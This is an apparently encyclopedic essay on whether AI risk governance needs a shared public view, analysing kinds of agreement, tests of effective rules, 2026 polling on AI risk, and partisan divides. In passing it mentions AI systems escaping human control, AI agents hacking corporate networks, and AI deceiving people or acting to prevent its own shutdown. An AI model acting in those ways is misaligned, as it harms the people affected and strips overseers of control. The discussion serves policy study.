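# Whether effective governance of AI risk needs a shared public view

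## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments through which societies try to steer the development and use of AI. Governments, companies and international bodies are building it while people disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is. Some expect it to threaten humanity's survival, while others regard it as an ordinary technology with ordinary faults. One position holds that good rules have to rest on a shared public view, meaning wide agreement among citizens on the issue. The opposing position holds that workable rules can come out of disagreement, as they do in other fields. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "agreement" may concern a fact, a value or a bill, "public" may mean nearly everyone or 51 per cent, and "needed" has several meanings.

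### Risk and governance

The phrase "AI risk" covers many kinds of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society, and include job losses and the weakening of people's ability to make their own informed choices. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental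 damage, which people ordinarily count as AI risks too.

The term "AI risk" covers both a biased program turning down a job applicant today and a future in which humans no longer control their machines, so two people who call AI "risky" may mean quite different things. Some present harms have documented victims, whereas the evidence on dangers from future capabilities comes, as Bengio and colleagues point out, from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This difference in evidence matters most for catastrophic risk, the possibility of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, which includes loss of control.

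Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If people will agree about the danger only once the evidence is conclusive, then requiring them to agree before governments act means, in practice, waiting for that evidence.

Governance is broader than regulation. Several works distinguish the two, including *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), which focuses on what marks a formal rule.

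*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) defines regulation as the formal rules that governments or regulators establish. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses a much broader definition of governance, which takes in institutions, processes, policies and norms as well as laws. It covers every stage from research to everyday use, and includes the rules AI should have as well as those it already has. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) names some well-known instruments: the AI Principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the European Union's AI Act. Only the AI Act is binding law, and its requirements grow stricter as the risk rises.

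Companies also make their own commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares arrangements that range from self-governance to treaties. They differ in whose consent they require. A treaty needs the consent of states and a statute usually needs a majority of legislators, while a company can adopt a safety framework without outside approval.

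### What people can agree on

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, take agreement apart by following the way a person arrives at a political preference. People hold values, they hold beliefs about what a policy will do, and from the two together they form a preference for one policy over another. Agreement can exist at any of these levels without existing at the others. The literature that Dryzek and Niemeyer survey also contains agreement on procedure. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for instance, accepts that citizens will differ but keeps consensus as the ideal for the procedures by which they decide. That makes four objects of agreement, which in the case of AI look like this:

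- Facts and probabilities: how likely is a catastrophe, and how much would a given rule reduce the chance of it?
- Values: how much should safety count against medical progress, economic growth or the freedom to innovate?
- Particular policies: should the law require developers to report serious incidents, or to obtain a licence?
- Procedures for deciding: who makes the rule, by what vote, and who can challenge it?

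Dryzek and Niemeyer illustrate the first three with the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through rainforest in the far north of Australia. People they call Pragmatists put the local community first, believed the road served it, and wanted to keep the road. Preservationists put the environment first, believed the road harmed it, and wanted to close the road. Optimists shared the Preservationists' leading value but agreed with the Pragmatists that the road should stay, because they thought it could help the environment, for example by bringing tourism that would spread concern for the forest.

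With AI, too, one citizen might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 5, yet both might want independent audits of the leading developers. In such an audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it, outsiders with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

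People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still support the same measure. Call that chance p, the share of it that a measure removes r, the harm H and the cost of the measure C. On a simple reckoning of expected costs and benefits, a measure is worth having when p × r × H is greater than C. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sceptical citizen puts p at 0.1%, the worried one puts it at 20%, and H is 100,000 units. If audits remove a tenth of the risk and cost 5 units, the sceptic expects a benefit of 10 units and the worried citizen expects 2,000, so both support them. If a ban on training larger models would remove the whole risk but cost 500 units, the worried citizen expects a benefit of 20,000 units and supports it, while the sceptic expects 100 and does not. Their agreement on audits therefore does not show that they agree about AI policy in general, let alone about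 the danger.

The citizens may also have different reasons for wanting audits, since the sceptic may care mostly about bias or poor security. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a particular decision but disagree about the reasons for it. A real case appears in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by writers who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and writers who expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. All of them endorse regular evaluation by independent auditors.

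Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100, but one may find that intolerable while the other accepts it for the sake of new medicines. Another two may share neither the estimate nor the values, oppose each other on every bill, and still accept the result of a fair vote. Crooked Timber's *Defending The Priority of Democracy* (2013) starts from something like the second situation. It treats persistent disagreement, including moral disagreement, as the normal condition of politics and examines which institutions should give it structure.

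The four objects overlap in places. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, observe that AI policy specialists disagree about how probable a danger must be before it warrants far-reaching action. They class this disagreement as epistemic and methodological, meaning that it concerns knowledge and how to get it. But the threshold also depends on whether a person would rather risk a needless restriction or a preventable disaster. That preference is at least partly a matter of values, so more evidence alone would not settle the disagreement.

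### How many must agree, and who

Any claim about a shared public view needs a threshold for how many people must agree. A bare majority is anything over half. A cross-party majority is more than half of each main party's supporters. Near-unanimity, perhaps nine in ten or above, leaves too few dissenters for a large opposing camp. An overall percentage may not show whether a majority is cross-party. Suppose two parties have equal numbers of supporters, and 60 per cent of the combined group favour a licensing law. If 60 per cent of each party favour it, the law has a cross-party majority. If 90 per cent of one party and 30 per cent of the other favour it, the total is the same, but there is no cross-party majority, and the partisan gap (the difference between the two parties' shares) is 60 percentage points. Neither the total nor the gap measures salience, which is how much weight people give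 the issue against others when, for example, they vote.

People can also share something weaker than agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer use the term "meta-consensus" for cases where people still disagree about which choice is best but accept that their opponents' values are legitimate, that their opponents' beliefs are credible, or that both sides face the same set of choices.

Who agrees matters as much as how many agree. The public is one possible group, but it matters whether this means people who answer a survey unprepared or people who have studied the subject. A deliberative poll, for example, questions a random sample before and after balanced reading and discussion. Experts are another possible group, but they do not currently share a single view that the public could adopt. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the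 finding that their opinions on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely. The group could also be the officials who write and enforce rules, or the states that sign treaties.

Some efforts to build agreement on AI are aimed mainly at these smaller circles. Bengio and colleagues seek a shared scientific understanding that governments can use, but recommend no particular policy. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of their advisory panel. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* for policymakers, strategists and researchers, hoping to turn polarised debates about very advanced AI into concrete strategies. Either project could succeed while the wider public remained divided.

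### What "needed" can mean

People who say that AI governance needs public agreement may mean that no legislature will adopt a rule without it. This is a claim about votes and political pressure, which researchers can test against the history of legislation. They may instead mean that the rule will not last or that people will not obey it, because a later government will repeal it or those it binds will look for ways around it. Testing this claim takes years of observation, and whether it is true likely depends on the rule. A duty on a dozen developers requires only those developers to comply, while a rule about how people use AI at work depends on millions of people.

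Legitimacy, by contrast, is a government's right to impose a decision on people, including those who oppose it. Counting the laws a government has passed cannot establish that it has this right. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen, whom Dryzek and Niemeyer quote, ties democratic legitimacy to whether equals could freely agree to an outcome after reasoning about it. Because they only need to be able to agree, an outcome might meet this standard even if a poll found people divided. John Rawls looked for agreement at a deeper level, in an overlapping consensus, where people with different moral and religious outlooks support the same basic political principles, each from within their own outlook.

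Finally, agreement might be needed to make a rule wise, meaning that it deals with the real danger without imposing unreasonable burdens. The case for consensus is least obvious here, because a whole society can share a mistake. The philosopher Karl Popper, as Dryzek and Niemeyer summarise him, thought that policy improves when people test and criticise it from many directions, which would make some disagreement an advantage.

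Claims of need also differ in strength. A condition is necessary if the result never occurs without it. A single AI law passed amid deep public division would refute the claim that broad public agreement is necessary for adopting such laws. A condition is sufficient if the result always follows from it, so one popular bill that died in committee would show that public support is not sufficient. A condition is merely helpful if it makes the result more likely. Testing whether agreement is helpful requires comparing many cases with and without it, and allowing for other causes.

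Writers do not always distinguish between what governance needs and what would help it. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* calls consensus among states and institutions "essential" to the responsible development of AI, which sounds like a necessary condition. Its reason is that a unified approach helps to establish consistent standards and fosters cooperation and trust. This supports only the weaker conclusion that consensus is helpful, since a country's rules might reduce harm at home even if its neighbours had different ones. The argument also does not address citizens' opinions, because the consensus it describes is among states and institutions.

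### Four tests of effective governance

Whether effective governance of AI risk needs a shared public view depends on what counts as effective, a question that researchers have studied for decades in the context of international environmental agreements. For Young (2011), the core concern is how far a set of rules helps to solve or ease the problem that led people to create it. Young distinguishes this from less ambitious conceptions that look only at outputs such as regulations. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness* compares the international arrangements on ozone depletion and climate change using three measures: output, outcome and impact. These usually mean the rules that people make, the change in behaviour that follows, and the change in the problem itself.

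Applied to AI, with the addition of time, this gives four tests. Effective governance consists of rules and institutions that

- a body with the power to do so has adopted;
- the people and organisations they bind obey;
- last, for example through a change of government; and
- reduce the harm at which they aim.

Adoption is the easiest to observe but, by itself, the least informative. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which examines North Carolina's record, warns that a government can add AI laws, inventories and oversight teams without giving residents anything they can use. Obedience is harder to establish because someone has to be able to check it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) therefore asks whether anyone can track how a country's rules are implemented, and whether an adverse finding by a safety reviewer leads to a remedy.

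AI changes quickly, so a rule can be durable even if its details change many times, as long as the protection it gives lasts. A law that stays on the books after changes in the technology have made it obsolete is not durable in this sense. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists adaptability, the ability to revise instruments as technologies and risks evolve, among the capacities that effective governance depends on.

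The reduction of harm matters most and is the hardest to show. Even with ordinary pollution, scholars can dispute what caused an improvement. Young notes that some credit part of the clean-up of the Rhine to factors other than the international arrangements for the river. Showing a reduction is harder with catastrophic risk, because when no catastrophe happens, there is no record of whether a rule prevented one. Judgements therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether audits find dangerous faults and whether developers then correct them. Breitmeier expects environmental regimes to need considerable improvements in knowledge and compliance before they can reach their goals, but improved knowledge among the parties to an agreement is different from a shared view among the public.

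Legitimacy is not one of the four tests. A government could impose a rule that makes people safer and that they obey for decades, even if it had no right to do so.

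## What people believe about AI's risks and benefits, and how firmly

Most of the recent evidence on public opinion about AI comes from the United States, where pollsters surveyed people repeatedly in autumn 2026, after AI agents hacked into corporate networks and some heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Large majorities of Americans fear harm from AI and want tighter rules. They agree less about how likely a catastrophe is, how fast development should go and who should write the rules, and some of their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

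### Beliefs about harm and benefit

Three American polls from the same few weeks give very different impressions of how many people think AI endangers humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October 2026, 62 per cent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

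These answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent can say that AI could endanger humanity, and feel somewhat concerned about it, without calling the risk high. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent consists of 38 per cent who were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, and the 38 per cent is close to the third who see a high risk in the ABC poll. A majority believes that a catastrophe is possible. None of the three questions produces a probability estimate, so the answers cannot show whether people agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

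More people worry about nearer harms. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Among voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent called AI a threat to American workers. When Quinnipiac asked adults which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Many people in the majority that fears AI therefore worry most about human misuse or lost jobs, which a law to prevent loss of control would not address.

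The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults what effect they expected AI to have over the next ten years. It surveyed 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320, most of them the same people, between 16 June and 19 July. The table, from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the percentages who expected a positive or a negative effect in each of 13 areas, and the difference between the two. The remaining respondents expected the good and bad effects to be equal, or were not sure.

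| Area | Survey | Positive | Negative | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | Spring | 56.6 | 15.8 | +40.8 |
| Effectiveness of government services | Spring | 23.6 | 30.6 | −7.0 |
| Education and skills | Summer | 28.5 | 39.8 | −11.3 |
| The economy | Spring | 19.1 | 37.7 | −18.6 |
| The creative arts | Spring | 22.0 | 43.3 | −21.4 |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 13.6 | 37.7 | −24.0 |
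| Mental health | Spring | 16.8 | 47.6 | −30.8 |
| The environment | Summer | 15.2 | 48.1 | −32.9 |
| US competition with China | Spring | 4.9 | 42.6 | −37.7 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | Summer | 12.4 | 51.4 | −39.0 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 11.6 | 58.0 | −46.5 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 10.8 | 60.9 | −50.1 |
| Privacy and data security | Summer | 6.4 | 69.1 | −62.8 |

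Medical research is the only area in which more people expect good than harm. Pessimism is most common about privacy, and it varies little with familiarity with AI. Among heavy users, 69 per cent expect a negative effect, as do 68 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month. The row on China is hard to interpret because a "negative" effect could mean that the United States will fall behind or that the rivalry will become more dangerous, and 30 per cent of respondents were not sure.

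When asked about the United States as a whole, 39 per cent of the summer respondents expected AI to have a negative effect, 18 per cent expected a positive one, and 35 per cent expected equally positive and negative effects. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by about two to one but were not a majority.

Many people expect both benefit and harm from AI. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, in which 69.5 per cent expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 per cent expected valuable ones. Since the two figures add up to 121 per cent, at least 21 per cent of respondents must have expected both.

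People also judge AI's effects on society separately from its effects on themselves, so someone who finds it useful at work can still think it harms the country. Nearly half of the respondents in the survey by Eom and colleagues rated AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24 per cent rated it that risky for themselves. In the ABC poll a year later, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, while 50 per cent said it was good for them.

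### Values and policies

On values, Americans broadly agree that safety comes first. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

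AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Fox News (2026) instead asked 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first. The public interest was the choice of 80 per cent, and 19 per cent chose innovation.

People agree less about whether to build AI at all. Eom and colleagues asked people whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. Half disagreed, just over a quarter agreed, and 24 per cent took neither side. About 36 per cent thought that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. A large majority can therefore want safety to come before innovation even though some of its members think it is wrong to create AI and others think it would be irresponsible not to.

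Support is highest for general policies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 per cent thought it very or somewhat important that the country establish guardrails for AI. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, was favoured by 86 per cent and opposed by 9 per cent. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent said it had done too much. Reuters and Ipsos found that majorities of both parties' supporters wanted stricter regulation. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters also oppose companies building superintelligent AI.

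An 86 per cent majority is very large, but Quinnipiac's question did not specify who sets the safety standards, what they contain or what happens to a company that fails to meet them. A bill has to settle all three, and however it does so, some supporters of the general idea might oppose it.

### Where agreement ends

People disagree about the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC survey, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. In May, 71 per cent had said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A difference of this size between two pollsters is not evidence of a trend.

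People who think development is too fast disagree about the remedy. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 47 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Yet very few Americans want to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. The word "until" probably explains much of the difference, because a conditional pause appeals to people who would reject a permanent one. A government that wanted to use this support would have to say what evidence would end the pause.

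Competition with China complicates the wish for a slowdown. Most CBS respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In a Pew Research Center survey of 22–28 June, 43 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important that their country lead the world in developing AI, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. Three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, although many were unsure.

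A country can't easily slow AI development and still move faster than a rival unless the rival slows down too. An agreement with China could in principle let the United States do both, but Americans are split on working with other countries. In the Fox survey, 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate its AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides.

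People also disagree about who should be in charge domestically. In the spring, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. Fifty-two per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states, and a third were not sure. In the Fox survey, 54 per cent wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility for addressing the issue, 51 per cent said the same of the federal government and 39 per cent of the states. Some of those who gave responsibility to industry may have meant that companies should regulate themselves, and others that companies should answer for the harm they do. The second meaning would fit better with Quinnipiac's finding that 74 per cent of adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

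People agree least on procedure. About half of the ABC respondents said they trusted neither political party to handle AI. Someone who shares that view and also distrusts the companies, but wants stronger rules, has no obvious institution to support.

### Other countries

Americans are not unusual in putting safety first. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

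Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one changes the likelihood that people pick a proposal. The format also makes it harder for respondents to choose an answer just because it sounds respectable, since a proposal that puts safety first may have other features they dislike.

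Across the seven countries, people chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. Whether the rules were government or private, or international or national, made only about a quarter as much difference. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43 per cent of pairs, so the 12-point gap implies that people chose the safety proposal about six times out of ten when the aims differed. That is a clear preference, but much narrower than the 80 to 19 split in the Fox survey, where American voters had nothing else to weigh.

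The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg could not rule out chance. Opinion on who should make the rules varied more. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to technology firms, Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

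Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international to national regulation, but the Chinese preferred national regulation and the Americans had no clear preference. Public support for international rules would matter most in these two countries, because an international agreement on the most advanced AI would achieve little without them.

People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI in general, and neither their political ideology nor their trust in government made a significant difference. The samples came from online panels with quotas for age, gender and education, and such panels miss people who are rarely online. This is probably a bigger weakness in India or South Africa than in Germany.

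Levels of worry about AI vary widely, even where people want similar things from regulation. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of people in South Korea. The median across 25 countries was 34 per cent.

### The public and the experts

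AI experts are much more optimistic about the technology than the public is. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

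Almost equal shares of the two groups, 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts, worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. They could therefore agree on the direction of policy even if their forecasts differed. But the interviews took place two years before the events of autumn 2026, and the figure for experts combines people who differ widely on how likely a loss of control is, as the first section noted.

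Lundgren and Tallberg compared the general public with elites, whom they define as people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Elites also preferred safety to innovation, though less strongly than the public, and their preference for government over private rule-making was stronger. Politicians and officials tend to come from this group, though its members are not AI specialists. If the pattern holds among politicians and officials, they may give innovation more weight than their voters would.

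### Opinions and non-attitudes

A percentage in a poll may overstate how many people have an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. A minority answered consistently, and the rest switched between the options much as if they were choosing at random. Converse called these answers "non-attitudes". People who have never thought about a subject make up an answer because an interviewer has asked for one, and these answers can still add up to a majority.

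People are likely to hold non-attitudes about AI, because it is technical and changes quickly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could assess whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Majorities accepted the benefits of very advanced AI as good reasons to develop it, and also accepted the risks as good reasons not to. Someone who finds both sets of reasons convincing might support or oppose development, depending on which reasons are fresh in their mind.

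Interviewing the same people twice is the best available test of how firmly they hold their views. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer of 2026 and calculated the correlation between their first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that it did not help at all. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the United States and 0.55 for new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. It was 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI and 0.66 for how often they used it, but those questions measure experience rather than opinion.

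In a simple version of Converse's account, some people always give the same answer and everyone else answers at random. If both groups' answers have the same average and spread, the correlation equals the share of people with fixed answers, which would be 64 per cent for AI's expected effect and 55 per cent for data centres.

This is too crude to take literally. A person who moves from "very negative" to "somewhat negative", or who changes their answer after learning something new, is not answering at random. Christopher Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions can produce unstable answers even from people with settled views. But the 0.64 comes from only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because Annenberg left out those who were not sure, who are the most likely to have no fixed opinion.

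Converse's correlations for policy questions were mostly lower, roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but his interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's were only about four months apart. Opinions about AI thus seem firmer than pure non-attitudes, though many people still change their answers.

Some people also changed their minds about data centres. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 per cent. The rise was just as large among people Annenberg interviewed twice, so it did not come from a change in who took part. Random answering would not move the results so far in one direction. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, and the share who thought the government had done too little went from 65 to 68 per cent. Both changes are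 small enough to be due to chance.

General worry about AI has been fairly steady over longer periods too. In October 2026, 62 per cent of voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could escape control and endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, despite the hacking by AI agents in between. Quinnipiac recorded more change. The share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September it was 53 per cent.

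Americans grew more pessimistic about AI while more of them were using it. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported in March that 27 per cent of Americans said they had never used AI tools, down from 33 per cent a year earlier.

### Wording and forced choices

Pollsters can create or remove a majority by deciding whether to offer a middle option. When Annenberg asked Americans about local data centres in the spring, 49 per cent were opposed and 30 per cent chose "neither". Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac found 65 per cent opposed in the same season. The two results are closer if the people who chose "neither" are left out, because 70 per cent of the remaining Annenberg respondents were opposed.

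Overall verdicts on AI also shift when a poll offers a middle answer. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided. A few months earlier, Annenberg offered a middle answer, and only 39 per cent expected a negative effect on the country and 18 per cent a positive one. The questions differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that many people who call AI good or bad when made to choose would rather say it is both. In a January 2026 survey by the Democratic-leaning firm Blue Rose Research (2026), 29 per cent were not sure whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society.

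Forced choices about China show how far opinion bends when caution has a price. Pollsters have put the trade-off in several ways:

- In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, found 50 per cent for using America's lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing, and 23 per cent for building powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China, according to TIME.
- In December 2025 about eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported for Fox News.
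- In April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

The cautious option wins each time, with support ranging from 50 per cent to about 80 per cent, but the options differed. "Careful development" would require little of anyone, whereas the AI Policy Institute's option involved preventing any country from building a powerful system.

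Mentioning China can also change the answer. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 19 per cent at first preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, the share rose to 33 per cent, still a minority. That 14-point shift is large for a single prompt, and opponents of regulation would repeat the message many times in a real campaign.

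The preference for caution therefore appears across different question wordings and pollsters with different politics, which would be unlikely if none of the respondents held a real opinion. The size of the preference is much less certain. An advocate can cite a real survey in which 80 per cent support caution, and an opponent can cite one in which most people want to beat China.

### How much people care

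Even a firm opinion may have little effect if people give it no weight, so surveys also need to measure salience, or how important people consider an issue. They usually do this by asking people to choose between issues. When the news outlet Puck (2026) asked voters in July for the biggest issue facing the country, 2 per cent chose AI and another 2 per cent put it second. The cost of living came first or second for 45 per cent. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield* (2026), a survey of 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts on 5–14 May, 1 per cent chose AI as the top priority for Congress.

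The results are similar when people answer in their own words. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), respondents could name up to five priorities for the government, and about seven in ten mentioned the economy, 44 per cent immigration and 41 per cent health care. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults in July 2026 and found that voters most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about economic issues, by a wide margin. Some of this concern may overlap with concern about AI, since a voter who fears losing a job to automation might well answer "jobs".

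AI is nevertheless becoming more important to the public, though it still ranks low. Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other. In December 2025, about 7 per cent of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed by Navigator Research (2026) counted AI among their five most important issues, and the share reportedly rose to 21 per cent in later Navigator polling. Navigator's figures are higher than Puck's because respondents can pick five issues instead of one or two. Most of these surveys predate the warnings and incidents of September 2026, so AI may matter more to people now.

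Voters seem to care much more about AI when a survey asks about it alone than when it asks for their top priority. In May 2026, 1 per cent of voters in Navigator's survey made AI their top priority for Congress, while 77 per cent of voters in the Fox survey said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The same person can give both answers if they want Congress to regulate AI soon but choose a candidate based on the price of groceries.

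## Whether AI is becoming a party issue

A large national majority for regulating AI would matter less if it came mostly from one party, because most American federal laws need votes from both. In 2026 most voters in each party still wanted more regulation, but the share was larger among Democrats, and politicians had begun to campaign against each other over AI. Whether this makes AI a polarised issue depends on the definition used.

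### What polarisation means

The partisan gap is the easiest thing to measure, but it shows how far apart two parties' supporters are, not where they stand. The gap is 25 points if 95 per cent of one party and 70 per cent of the other favour a law, and also if 60 and 35 per cent do. In the first case, most supporters of both parties want the law. In the second, if everyone has an opinion, the parties have opposed majorities, which is what people usually mean when they call an issue polarised. In the United States, the parties already have opposed majorities on one AI question, whether to coordinate regulation with other countries.

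Party sorting means that people's opinions come to match their party more closely. It can happen without any change in overall public opinion. Suppose each party has 100 supporters and 60 in each favour a licensing law. If 30 Republicans who favour the law become Democrats, and 30 Democrats who oppose it become Republicans, then 90 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans favour it. Nobody has changed their mind about the law and 120 of the 200 people still favour it, but Republican legislators now have few voters who want it. People can also sort by keeping their party and changing their opinion to fit. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky found in *The Partisan Sort* (2009) that this is more common in the United States.

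People can also be divided by dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012) measured it in *Affect, Not Ideology* by asking people how warmly they felt towards each party and how they would feel if their child married one of its supporters. Two people can intensely dislike each other's parties and still agree about AI, but their dislike becomes a problem for AI policy once one party publicly backs a proposal.

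### Applying the definitions

In summer 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Another 12 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount. Only 8 per cent of Democrats and 9 per cent of Republicans said it had done too much, so the parties differ over whether there is enough regulation rather than whether there is too much.

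The Republican majority is thin, however, and would disappear if about one in seven of the Republicans who said "too little" changed their answer. In the spring it was even thinner, at 53 per cent, which was too close to half to be sure of a majority in a sample of about 500 Republicans.

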